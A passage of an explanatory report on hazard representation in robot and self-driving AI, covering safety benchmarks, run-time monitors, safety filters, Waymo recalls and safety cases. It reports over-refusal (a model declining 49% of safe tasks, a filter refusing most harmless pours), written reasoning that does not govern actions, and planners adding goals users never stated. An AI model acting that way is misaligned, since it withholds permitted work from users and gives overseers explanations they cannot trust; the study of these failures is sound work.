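A typical network cuts each image into small patches and turns every patch, and every word of the instruction, into a list of numbers. These lists pass through many layers, which update each list based on the others. A vision-language model turns the result into words, while a vision-language-action model turns it into a movement, often as seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for whether it is open. The robot moves, takes new images and repeats the process. Engineers train the network mainly on recordings of successful tasks, adjusting it to reproduce the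 recorded movements.

End-to-end driving models work similarly, but often also take in the car's recent motion. Many produce a path, which is a list of points for the car to reach over the next few seconds. Some also write a reason for the path, such as that a pedestrian is about to cross.

A network may lack a human concept, such as the danger of putting a battery on a stove, and treat the stove as just another flat surface. It may also contain the concept, and the concept may affect the robot's movement. Or the concept may be present but unused, so that the network's internal numbers distinguish a stove from a tray, and it might even answer a question about the danger correctly, but the gripper still puts the battery on the stove.

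Sinha and colleagues classify failures in a similar way. In faulty reasoning, the plan itself is wrong, as when a robot plans to switch off a building's power outside scheduled maintenance. In faulty action, the robot carries out a correct plan badly, as when it crushes the bag of crisps it was supposed to pick up. The reasoning and the action can also disagree, as when a robot does the right thing for the wrong reason. This is easy to miss because nothing goes wrong until the situation changes.

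### Asking about hazards

Most safety tests for these models examine their reasoning. They test what roboticists call semantic safety, where the danger depends on what things are as well as where they are. Google DeepMind released ASIMOV, its first benchmark for semantic safety, with the paper *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025). *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the company's first report on its robot models, scored safety by how often a model's judgement matched people's.

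Jindal and colleagues' questions about injuries belong to the second version, ASIMOV-2.0. Models scored lower as the questions came closer to what a robot has to do. The best models reached only 74% when judging how an action would affect the risk. Claude Opus 4.1 was 27% less accurate at recognising risks in videos than in text, and GPT-5 was 40% less accurate.

In another test, each model received a rule about the robot's body, such as a weight limit, and had to point only at pictured objects that the robot could safely handle. The models broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Many of the top models' mistakes involved the gripper's shape and type, perhaps because people write a lot about what a person can lift but very little about what will twist out of a simple clamp. This gap may be easy to narrow, since Jindal and colleagues got the lowest rate of violations from a model they had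 trained on just 200 extra examples.

Those models are now more than a year old. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including some of the strongest from autumn 2026, on 1,632 tasks with computer-generated images. Each model had to identify any risk, describe a suitable next step, and choose a type of response, such as going ahead, refusing, asking a question or taking precautions. An answer counted only if it passed every check that applied. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 56.1% on single images and 61.5% on sequences of images. GPT-5 marked the written parts of the answers, and its marks matched those of human experts on about 93% of a sample.

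Few of the best models' errors were reckless. Claude Opus 5.5 never agreed to a harmful request, but it failed to go ahead with 49% of the safe tasks shown in single images. In sequences that called for precautions, GPT-6 Astra proposed inadequate handling in 27.1% of the cases where it had identified the risk and chosen the right response.

Some of the success did not depend on seeing the hazard. When Cui and colleagues removed the pictures, GPT-5.6 Sol still got 32.3% of the single-image tasks completely right, compared with 50.3% with them. The wording of an instruction can reveal that a task is dangerous, but in a real kitchen the instruction is often harmless and the danger comes from something on the worktop.

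Developers don't rely on good answers alone either. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* presents the model as the company's safest and reports gains in following safety instructions. But the model outputs only text, and its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to rely on it for safety-critical work such as healthcare or transport. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) combines reasoning about safety with separate low-level systems for tasks such as avoiding collisions. The survey *From bits to atoms* (2026) treats text-only benchmarks as useful but limited and argues that evaluation has to move to physical action.

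### Watching what the arm does

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested robot movement in *HazardArena*, using pairs of simulated scenes that require nearly the same motion but differ in danger. In one pair, the robot has to put a power bank on a tray in one scene and on a stovetop in the other. They trained four vision-language-action models on demonstrations of safe tasks only, then instructed them to do both the safe and the dangerous tasks.

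As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the dangerous ones. By the end of training, a model called π0 completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the dangerous ones. The 33% figure understates the problem, because a robot that drops the power bank just above the stove doesn't count as completing the task. π0 reached the point just before the harm in 61% of the dangerous runs.

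The researchers then repeated the test on a real robot arm, with a soft mannequin in place of a baby and harmless substitutes for other hazards.

| Training of π0 | Safe tasks completed | Dangerous tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe demonstrations only | 46.0% | 39.6% |
| Safe demonstrations, plus examples of stopping before the harm | 47.4% | 0.4% |

With the first kind of training, the arm completed the dangerous handover to the mannequin in 82 of 100 trials. Its training included no demonstrations of a robot declining a task, so the model may have been unable to act on the danger even if its network represented it.

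Chen and colleagues suspect that the concept was present but unused, because training on movements can suppress or bypass what the original model had learned about safety. They point out that the vision-language model they used to check tasks before the robot did any harm caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard. But this checker was a separate model, so its answers don't show what π0's own network contained. It also missed every hazard to property, a category that includes throwing away someone's wallet.

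The fall to 0.4% is encouraging, but the model may not have learned what makes a task dangerous. The two scenes in a pair have different instructions as well as different objects, so the model could have learned to stop when the instruction contains certain words. In simulation, the failures remaining after the extra training were mostly in pairs whose two scenes looked alike and required almost the same movement, which suggests that the models had partly learned surface patterns.

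### When the stated reason and the movement disagree

A driving model's written reasons can reveal which concept governs its path only if the path depends on the text. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of models that write out their reasons, points out that some produce the text and the path from the same visual features without using the text to choose the path. In those models, the text may be an explanation after the fact.

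Training data can encourage this. In *XCoT-VLA* (2026), software determines what a car did in a recorded drive, including in the six seconds after the moment being explained, and then prompts vision-language models for a reason that fits. If the driver slowed because she had noticed a child between two parked cars, the generated reason could instead be the junction ahead.

Researchers can test whether a driving model's written reasons affect its path by changing those reasons. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) inserted contradictory reasons for the same scene, some calling for emergency braking and others for a turn or hard acceleration. The paths hardly changed as long as the models had either camera images or the car's recent motion. The inserted reasons had no measurable effect on Nvidia's driving model Alpamayo 1.5.

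*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) reports a related test that left the models' own reasons unchanged. For two Alpamayo models, the direction in the text (left or right) gave almost no information about which side the path ended on. Scoring direction by where the path ends can mislead, because a car that keeps left on a road that bends right can still end up to the right. But another model, AutoVLA, did far better under the same scoring.

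The evidence on Alpamayo 1.5 conflicts, however. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) cites VLADriveBench, a driving-simulator evaluation that found that this model's reasoning does affect its actions, while that of a model called ORION does not. The text may influence speed more than steering, which would explain part of the conflict, since VLADriveBench checked whether the car sped up, slowed down or held its speed as stated. It would not explain all of it, because the reasons inserted in *CausalDriveBench* also included braking and accelerating. Whether written reasoning affects driving seems to depend on the model and the test. A developer who offers written reasons as evidence of safety should therefore first show that changing the reason changes the path.

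Robots that separate language from movement more strictly can fail earlier in the process. In *Lost Between Mind, Model Collaboration, and Motion*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied four commercial robots in which a large language model chooses an action and a smaller program carries it out. In more than 133,000 trials, they searched for inputs that made a robot move when nobody had asked it to. In about 89% of the 1,388 mismatches they classified, the language model had added a goal that the user never stated. The smaller program had misread the language model's output in only 78 cases. In most of these failures, the language model and the program agreed with each other but not with the user, so a check that compares only those two would have missed them.

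These shares come from a deliberate search for failures, so they don't show how often robots go wrong in ordinary use. Nearly half of the cases came from a planner that Huang and colleagues had themselves connected to two of the robots. Because these robots choose from a fixed list of actions, they have less room for faulty movement than a model that controls a gripper directly. With the same 19 actions, one robot produced no mismatches under one personality setting and 140 under another.

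### Looking inside the network

To test whether a network has the concept of a hazard, researchers can check whether they can use a simple formula, like the linear map in the alignment score, to predict from the network's internal numbers which new scenes contain a hazard.

Even if it can, the movement may not depend on the distinction. Researchers can test this by steering, which means changing the numbers as if the hazard were there, and seeing whether the robot moves differently. Sinha and colleagues describe such work on robots as small but growing. They cite a 2025 study by Häon and colleagues on steering vision-language-action models, and a 2026 study by Swann and colleagues that found features in such models that people can interpret and steer. Swann and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that translate the internal numbers into a long list of features, only a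 few of which are active at once.

These methods could help distinguish an absent concept from one that is present but unused, which is difficult to do just by watching the arm. But features need careful interpretation, because one that becomes active whenever the robot sees a stove could represent danger, shiny metal or kitchens in general.

### What an inspectable layer is worth

Waymo's hybrid driving model uses learned embeddings but also checks each path against explicit objects, whereas Tesla and Wayve rely more on end-to-end networks.

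Supporters of end-to-end systems have a good argument about performance. Any hand-designed layer can discard something important, as Uber's four categories did with the woman pushing a bicycle. Sinha and colleagues add that mismatches in representation or timing between two layers can cause unsafe behaviour that neither layer would produce alone. Waymo can reply that its embeddings contain much of what the object list leaves out.

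Explicit objects have a real advantage in testing because they let engineers check separately whether the software detects a child and whether the car slows down for one. Engineers can also reject any path that runs through an occupied space. A company with an end-to-end network can answer that only the whole car's behaviour matters, and that it can test this just as well in simulation. But serious failures are rare, and as the school bus calculations showed, it takes an enormous number of clean encounters to prove that a failure is very unlikely.

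It also makes diagnosis easier. After the Tempe crash, for example, Uber could correct how its software handled every object whose label changed. With an end-to-end network, engineers can retrain on the scene where it failed without knowing the cause. This may be quicker, but it gives them less reason to expect the correction to work in scenes that look different.

Even so, an object list doesn't fully explain what a hybrid system does. If embeddings also reach the planner, the car may respond to something that isn't on the list or ignore something that is. A layer that checks paths against the list can protect only the people on it, so it would not have helped the woman under the Cruise car. A written reason for a path is an even weaker safeguard unless the path depends on it.

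### Changing only the hazard

Someone who asks a model about a hazard is telling it what to look for, and the model answers in words, as its pretraining taught it to do. When a robot controlled by the same model carries a mug, nobody asks about hazards, and a part of the network trained on demonstrations chooses the movement. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the same concept governs the movement. A better test is to change only the hazard and compare what the robot does.

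Suppose a robot arm has to carry a full mug across a table. In one scene, a laptop lies on the shortest path, and in the other, a plastic tray of the same size and colour lies there instead. The instruction, lighting and starting position are the same. If the arm carries the mug over both, the danger to the laptop doesn't affect its path, however well the model answers questions about coffee and keyboards.

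A detour around the laptop isn't conclusive either, because the arm might be reacting to the pattern of the keys. The experimenter needs varied pairs of scenes, and a third scene with an equally visible but harmless change, such as a red mat. She also has to confirm that the arm can make the detour, because if it can't, it will take the same path whether or not its network represents the danger.

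Because these models don't always produce the same motion, each scene also needs many runs. If the arm passes over the tray in 90 of 100 runs and over the laptop in 85 of 100, the difference is 5 percentage points with a margin of error of about 9 points, so it could easily be chance. If the arm passes over the laptop in only 20 runs, changing the object clearly affected its path.

Asking the model about the same scenes makes the test more informative:

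| | The path changes with the hazard | The path stays the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model answers correctly | The concept probably governs the movement | The concept is probably present but unused |
| The model answers wrongly | The movement depends on the hazard, or on something that accompanies it, but the model can't say so | There is no sign of the concept |

*HazardArena* comes close to this test, but its instructions change along with the danger. Keeping the instruction fixed would be more realistic, since a user will usually say where to put the mug without mentioning the laptop.

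Engineers could test a car in the same way, in simulation or with edited recordings. One pair of scenes, based on the Santa Monica collision, could show the same street and queue of cars, once with children and a crossing guard on the pavement and once with office workers. If the car drives past both at 17 mph, it isn't slowing down for the school drop-off, even though its software may be able to describe one perfectly.

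## What should a robot do when its representation may be wrong?

Before a robot goes into service, engineers can test it by changing only the hazard in a situation. This can show that the robot won't steer around a laptop or slow down for a school drop-off, but it works only for hazards the engineers have thought of. For other hazards, the robot needs to notice during use that its representation may be wrong, and then respond safely. Engineers call the noticing run-time monitoring. A robot can be good at noticing and bad at responding, or the reverse. In April 2026, for example, a Waymo car detected water that might be too deep to cross, but only slowed down before driving on.

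### Is this scene unfamiliar?

The simplest monitor compares each new input with the training data. A network turns the camera image into an embedding, and the monitor measures its distance from the nearest embeddings of training images. If the distance is unusually large, the monitor raises an alarm. Engineers can also train an ensemble (several networks trained on the same data) and compare the networks' outputs, which tend to differ more on unfamiliar scenes.

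Neither method suits large pretrained models well. Sinha and colleagues point out that ensembles of them need too much computing power, and that engineers can rarely examine the data used to train a model they have adopted. They also ask what "unfamiliar" could mean for a model trained on the internet. Its training data probably includes many pictures of forks and faces, but perhaps very few taken by a camera mounted behind the fork.

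An unfamiliar scene isn't necessarily dangerous. A new tablecloth may produce an unusual embedding but be harmless, while a child's hand beside a feeding robot may be at risk even though it looks like thousands of training images. A monitor therefore works better if it checks for uncertainty about things that affect the task. The changing labels in the Tempe crash were a sign of such uncertainty, and the software could have slowed the car for that reason alone, before it had identified the object.

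### Predictions that widen when people do something unexpected

A robot can also check its predictions about people against what they do next. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) tests this with a small drone flying near a person on foot. The drone predicts that the person will walk straight to their goal. It uses β to measure how well this prediction fits the person's movements, just as a robot arm used β to measure how well its features explained a correction.

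The drone considers about ten possible values of β and updates the probability of each as she walks. If the high values become less likely, the drone spreads its prediction of her path over more directions and leaves her more room.

A made-up example with two values of β shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose she can step in five directions. If β is high, she has a 92% chance of stepping towards her goal and a 2% chance of stepping in each other direction. If β is zero, each direction has a 20% chance. The drone starts out 90% sure that β is high, and then she steps to the left twice.

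| | Probability that β is high | Predicted chance of a step towards the goal | Predicted chance of a step in each other direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before she moves | 90% | 85% | 4% |
| After one step to the left | 47% | 54% | 11% |
| After two steps to the left | 8% | 26% | 19% |

The drone can make room for her without working out why she turned.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. On some walks, people had to go around a coffee spill that the drone did not represent. When the drone updated β, it almost always kept a safe distance. With β fixed at a high or low value, it came closer to people and took longer to reach its goal. On other walks, people went to a place that the drone did not know was a goal. Updating β did not increase the drone's distance from people on these walks, but it saved the drone several seconds.

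The people in these recordings couldn't react to the drone, and a laboratory tracking system measured their positions far more precisely than a robot could on a street. The drone also accepted a path if the chance of a collision stayed below 1% at each moment, which can add up to more than 1% over a whole flight. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this is optimistic, and rely on the drone to keep replanning.

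This method might have helped in Tempe, where the woman repeatedly moved in ways the software hadn't predicted, but only if the car had kept its estimate of β each time the software changed her label. It would have done little for the girl in Santa Monica, because a car can't recognize that someone is moving unexpectedly until it has detected her.

### When should a robot ask for help?

A robot that uses a language model to choose its next step can ask a person when it is unsure, but the model's stated confidence is unreliable. A model may give its answers a probability of 90% and be right much less often. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem with KnowNo, a system that uses a statistical method called conformal prediction.

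In one of their examples, someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The language model lists possible actions, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability. With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, the method works like this:

1. Collect 99 earlier cases for which a person has marked the right option.
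2. Give each case an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option.
3. Multiply 99 + 1 by 0.9, which gives 90, and take the 90th smallest error score as the threshold.
4. In a new case, work out 1 minus the probability of each option, and keep every option for which the result is no higher than the threshold.
5. Act if exactly one option remains, and otherwise ask.

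Suppose the threshold is 0.7, so the robot keeps any option with a probability of at least 0.3. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both remain and the robot asks which one the person means. If the model gives them 0.80 and 0.15, only the plastic bowl remains and the robot goes ahead without asking.

The method works because, if the new case is like the 99 earlier ones, the error score of its right option is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the right option is still on the robot's list.

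KnowNo meets its target success rate even if the language model is bad at judging its own confidence, because a worse model leads to a higher threshold and more questions. In kitchen tasks with a target of 85%, KnowNo asked for help in 67% of cases with one language model and 86% with a weaker one, and it met the target with both.

A real robot doing these tasks chose the right plan 62% of the time without help and 87% of the time when it could ask for help. Even when it could ask, it completed only 76% of the tasks, because it couldn't always carry out the plan it had chosen. The questions could also become tiresome. In a task with several steps, where the target success rate was only 75%, the robot asked for help at least once in 92% of trials.

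The guarantee depends on the new cases resembling the calibration cases. A robot calibrated on one person's weekday breakfasts may get very different requests at a birthday party, and the calculation would not show that the 90% no longer applies. Even when the assumption holds, 90% is only an average across requests. If one request in ten involves medicine, a robot that is always wrong about medicine and always right about everything else still meets the target.

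Ren and colleagues also assume that the text given to the language model includes every relevant object. If the camera software misses a metal fork in the plastic bowl, the robot may be left with one option and microwave the fork without asking. They also assume that the person answers correctly, but the remote worker in Michigan did not when a Waymo car asked about a school bus.

### Can a safety filter see what the planner misses?

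A safety filter checks each action before the robot carries it out, and switches to a backup action if the original looks dangerous. Engineers traditionally gave filters exact positions and speeds, but these are little help in detecting hazards such as burnt food. Newer filters use a world model, a network that compresses camera images into an embedding, called a latent, and predicts how each action will change it. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) trained such a filter entirely on a world model's predictions. People only had to label which recorded images showed a failure, such as a spill, so the robot did not have to cause more failures while the filter learned.

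The filter gives each latent a safety margin, which is negative if the robot has already failed. It then values an action by the worst margin the robot would reach if it took that action and did its best to stay safe afterwards:

value of action = the smaller of (margin now, best value available at the next step)

Suppose a pan has a margin of 8 but is heating fast. Leaving it on the hotplate for another step has a value of −2, because that is the best value the robot can still reach afterwards. Lifting it at once has a value of 5 for the same reason. The filter rejects waiting, and the robot lifts the pan.

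A safety filter that relies on a robot's latent representation can prevent overheating only if that representation includes information about heat. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax on a hotplate, with a filter meant to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. With an ordinary camera and an infrared one, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. With only the ordinary camera, it failed in 17 of 20.

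A routine accuracy check could easily have missed this problem. Software that classified the ordinary camera images as safe or overheated was right 87% of the time, mainly because most images were safe. When Kim and colleagues gave safe and overheated images equal weight, its accuracy fell to 63%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

Training the world model to predict infrared images from ordinary ones improved the filter. Using only the ordinary camera, the robot then lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but often much earlier than necessary. It had learned that lifting prevents overheating, but it still could not measure the temperature.

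The researchers also tested whether the robot could predict a spill from an opaque bottle that might contain rice. Using only a camera, its world model rated more than half of the movements that caused a spill as unlikely to cause one. The researchers used conformal prediction to set a stricter threshold, meant to miss about 12% of spills. The robot then spilled rice in 14% of trials with a full bottle, close to the target, but it refused to pour in 82% of trials with an empty bottle, which couldn't spill. With a touch sensor on its finger as well, it spilled just as rarely and refused only 40% of the harmless pours.

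A latent can also leave out something that the camera shows. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, simulated a ball steered by software through a maze with one block. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. The camera images showed the block, but the planner's latent hardly recorded it. A filter that used this latent gave the same result for both scenes in every pair.

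| What the filter uses | Scene pairs it told apart | Block hazards it accepted | Safe actions it refused | Goals the ball reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The planner's own latent | 0% | 15.3% | 30% | 39% |
| The latent of a world model also trained on safety labels | 10% | 11.6% | 32% | 32% |
| The latent of a separate network trained only on safety labels | 86% | 2.9% | 16% | 72% |

Mootz and colleagues had calibrated all three filters to accept about 2% of hazards, and overall the filters did. The problem with the block didn't show in the overall rate because most hazards were walls. For example, if 100 of 1,000 hazards involved the block, a filter that accepted 15 of those and 5 of the other 900 would have an overall rate of exactly 2%.

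They also measured how much each latent mixes safe actions with dangerous ones, by sorting similar latents and actions into groups. With the planner's latent, about 96% of the safe actions shared a group with at least one dangerous action, compared with about 45% for the separate network. They prove that a filter that treats everything in a group the same way would have to refuse all of those safe actions to stop every recorded hazard. Real filters can distinguish between cases within a group, which is why the ones in the table refused far fewer safe actions.

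A monitor that uses the same representation as the planner can miss the same hazards. It can still help with hazards that the representation does contain. Without a filter, the ball hit a wall in 37% of runs. The filter on the planner's latent cut this to 1%, and the separate network cut it to 6%. These results come from one simulated maze, so the percentages may be very different on a real robot.

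Giving the monitor its own network helps if the sensors capture the hazard but the planner's network discards it, as happened with the block. It won't help much if a pan's heat barely shows in the picture, and the robot then needs another sensor. *AnySafe* (2025), a method for changing a filter's constraints while the robot is in use, has the same limitation. The paper explains that the filter identifies failures by their similarity in the latent space, where a hot pan may look very similar to a cold one.

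### Slowing down for a flood

A robot can detect a possible danger and still respond badly, as Waymo's flood recall shows. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The car detected that the water might be impassable but carried on at reduced speed. Four days later, Waymo decided to recall all 3,791 affected driving systems.

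Slowing down is a sensible response to many kinds of uncertainty, because it gives the sensors more time and shortens the stopping distance. But it doesn't reduce the danger from the water's depth, so the car needed to stop before the water and turn back or wait.

On the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed its cars' operating conditions as an interim remedy, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. These restrictions don't rely on the car's own view of the water, so they can protect a car that misjudges the depth. But they can fail if a road floods where nobody expected it to.

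About a month later, videos showed two Waymo cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta. Waymo then suspended its service in six cities in Texas, Georgia and Tennessee, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter dated 11 May, noted that the final remedy was still being developed and required Waymo to submit a description of it.

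### Closed lanes

Waymo also restricted where its cars could drive after they entered closed freeway lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cases from April 2026 in which cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo limited freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

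Waymo gave two possible causes, which could also have acted together. The cars may have failed to recognise the construction zones, or they may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway and driven into the zones as a result.

Waymo's recall covered 3,871 driving systems. The new software improved recognition, changed the priorities, and made a car slow down when it detected a possible construction zone. That last change is useful because the car no longer has to confirm that it is in a construction zone before slowing down. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished updating its driverless cars by 29 June.

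The problem returned in the autumn. The Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, in *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, cites recall documents listing eight cars that entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo narrowed its cars' operating conditions on 6 November, but three more entered closed lanes on 9 November, and Waymo added more restrictions over the next two days. California then barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, and the company stopped using freeways in the rest of the country too, according to The Straits Times. Waymo filed another recall on 19 November and was still working on the remedy. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the recall covers 4,488 vehicles.

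None of the 11 autumn incidents caused a collision or an injury. We can't tell whether the cars entered closed lanes less often after the June software update, because we don't know how far they drove on freeways. But the three cases on 9 November show how hard it is to restrict only the dangerous places. A company can add planned roadworks to its maps in advance, but not a lane that police close without notice. Keeping the cars off freeways altogether avoids this problem, although it makes journeys longer.

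On 19 November, Waymo also filed a recall for its recent update on police directing traffic, which followed a collision in May. According to Tiền Phong, a car correctly stopped for a police officer directing traffic by hand. Crossing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer, and when the junction ahead looked clear, it drove on without permission and hit another vehicle. The car should have treated the officer's signal as still in force until it detected a new one.

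### When every car needs help at once

A car that stops and asks for help relies on someone to answer soon. That is a problem when many cars stop at once, as Waymo's did during the San Francisco power cut in December 2025.

Suppose 300 cars each send one question during an ordinary ten-hour day, and each answer takes 30 seconds. A question arrives every two minutes on average, so a single worker could usually keep up. If a power cut makes all 300 cars ask at once, the last car waits ten minutes even with 15 workers. By then, the stationary cars may have blocked each other and any ambulance behind them.

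Calibrating how often cars ask for help on average doesn't prevent many of them from asking at once. Sinha and colleagues warn more generally that a robot that hands over control too readily can overwhelm the people meant to help it. Cars therefore need a default for foreseeable outages that doesn't depend on an answer from a person. At a dark traffic light, for example, a car can treat the junction as an all-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to do, and ask for help only if that looks unsafe.

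### Where is it safe to stop?

A robot's fallback state is the condition it enters to reduce risk when it can't safely continue. Driving standards call this the minimal risk condition. The right fallback depends on the task, though people often assume it means standing still. In the maze, the filter's backup was to brake, and the ball stayed safe once it had stopped. Mootz and colleagues' safety guarantee depends on having a backup like that. In the wax test, however, holding the pan still caused it to overheat.

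One way to decide is to compare the expected harm of each choice. A robot should stop if

chance that the hazard is real × harm if it continues > harm from stopping

Suppose a car estimates a 5% chance of deep water ahead, and driving into it would cause 100 units of harm. The expected harm of continuing is then 5 units. On a quiet street, the expected harm of stopping might be 1 unit, so the car should stop. In a fast freeway lane, where another vehicle could hit it from behind, the expected harm of stopping might be 20 units, which is worse than continuing. Taking an exit before the water might have an expected harm of only 2 units, which would make it the best of the three options.

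This calculation is weak because the 5% comes from the representation that may be wrong. A more cautious approach is to look for an action that is acceptable under every interpretation the car can't rule out. If the water could be either a puddle or a flood, stopping short of it on a quiet street is safe in both cases, so the car can stop without first asking anyone which it is.

The best fallback state depends on what the robot is doing when the doubt arises.

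| Situation | Danger of simply stopping | Other choices | Sensible default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A car in a live freeway lane | Traffic behind may hit it | Pull onto the shoulder, or drive slowly to an exit | Use the shoulder or exit if the way there is clear; otherwise stop in the lane with hazard lights on |
| A car that may have hit a person | It may block traffic | Pull over | Stay still until someone has checked around and under the car |
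| A feeding robot with a spoon in someone's mouth | The spoon may injure the person or get in the way if they cough | Withdraw, or let the arm give way | Withdraw slowly the way the spoon came in, but give way if the person bites or pushes |
| A robot supporting a person's weight | Cutting the power may drop them, and freezing may leave them hanging | Lower them, or hold them until help arrives | Hold them, then lower them slowly onto a seat or bed |

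When a car on a freeway may be misreading its surroundings, it may have to choose a fallback with the same faulty software that caused the problem. To pull over, it must detect that the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane requires much less information, so it may be the only reasonable choice if several sensors fail at once. After a collision in San Francisco, a Cruise car pulled over instead of staying in its lane, relying on software that had lost track of the woman underneath it.

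A feeding robot with a spoon in someone's mouth has no time to ask a question, and the person can hardly answer one. Withdrawing the spoon immediately isn't always safe, because the person may have bitten down on it. A force sensor can sense this even if the camera's view is poor. The robot should stop pulling when it detects resistance, let its arm move with the person's head, and withdraw once they let go. A large button or switch within reach would give the person another way to trigger the withdrawal.

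A robot that helps someone out of bed needs more than an emergency stop that cuts the power. Cutting the power may be right when the robot's arm is about to hit someone, but if the arm is holding someone up, it could make them fall unless the joints have brakes that lock when the power goes off. Locked brakes would still leave the person stuck, so a carer must also be able to lower the person by hand. To choose between stopping and lowering, the robot has to detect whether it is carrying a person's weight. It can do this by measuring the load on its joints, even if its cameras don't recognise anyone.

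## What must a safety case show, and do current rules ask for it?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. It lets people outside a company check the company's reasons for thinking that its robot will stop, wait or withdraw at the right moment. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms since the 1990s, and regulators are now adopting the format for self-driving cars.

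A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the car stays stopped for a loading school bus". The argument breaks the claim into smaller claims and explains why together they are enough to support it. Evidence, such as test results or road data, supports the smallest claims. A claim and everything beneath it form a branch. A useful safety case also names in advance the evidence that would defeat each claim, because otherwise the company can explain away every failure.

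### The car stays stopped for a loading school bus

An example branch for this claim starts with the human concepts the car needs. The car needs to distinguish a school bus from a public bus and detect whether the school bus's red lights and stop arm are active. It needs to allow for children who may be crossing where its sensors can't detect them. It also needs to treat the signals as the bus driver's order to stop, which lasts until the signals end, even if other vehicles drive past. Many states exempt oncoming traffic on a divided road, so the car also needs to identify what counts as a divide.

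| Step | Claim | Evidence | What would defeat the claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concepts | The list covers every distinction that a careful driver needs | Traffic laws, interviews with bus drivers and crossing guards, bus-camera footage | An encounter that depends on a distinction missing from the list |
| Recognition | The software detects active signals from every approach | Recordings of many buses, with separate results for each direction, light pattern and type of weather | One set of conditions with too many misses, even if the average is good |
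| Meaning | The software treats the signals as an order that outranks keeping the road clear | Logged predictions, and paired scenes that differ only in the signals | A prediction that the bus needs the car to move, even if the car stayed still |
| Action | The car stays still whatever other traffic does | Track tests and simulations in which other cars pass or sound their horns | The car moves while the signals are active |
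| Updates | Each release behaves at least as well as the last | Replays of recorded encounters, and new track tests when related software changes | A kind of violation that first appears after a release |
| Use on the road | The company finds its own failures | A log of every encounter, checked against bus cameras | A citation for a violation that the company's monitoring missed |

Recognition, meaning and action all have to work, so their failure rates add up. If each fails in at most 1 in 300,000 encounters, the car fails in at most 1 in 100,000, whether or not the failures are connected. But by the rule of three, the company would need about 900,000 encounters without a failure to show that even one of the three meets that limit. It can reduce the testing needed by making the car stay still if it detects either the lights or the stop arm. If each detector misses 1 in 600 buses and their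 mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same bus once in 360,000 encounters. But low sun could blind both at once, so the company has to test for shared causes of failure.

The claim about updates depends on knowing which software the branch relies on. If Waymo's safety case had listed the software that predicts other road users' intentions under the school bus claim, the August 2025 change to that software should have triggered new school bus tests before the release. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) proposes maintaining the argument and the requirements it rests on throughout a vehicle's life.

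Outsiders can test part of this branch. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a University of Michigan test track. The system demonstrated 6 of 14 driving skills and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. We can't infer from this how a commercial robotaxi would do, but we can see that an independent test can identify a system that isn't ready. Passing such a test is weaker evidence that a system is ready. The industry consortium AVSC describes such skills as a starting point for further assessment and one contribution to a manufacturer's safety case.

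### The feeding robot does not advance while the user is swallowing

The concepts in this branch are harder to list because they differ between users. The robot has to distinguish "swallowing" from "finished swallowing", since some people need several swallows for one bite, and both from chewing, coughing and being ready for more. The user, her caregivers and a speech and language therapist should draw up the list together. If one of them relies on a pause to judge when to offer the next bite, and the list omits that pause, the claim that the list is complete would be false.

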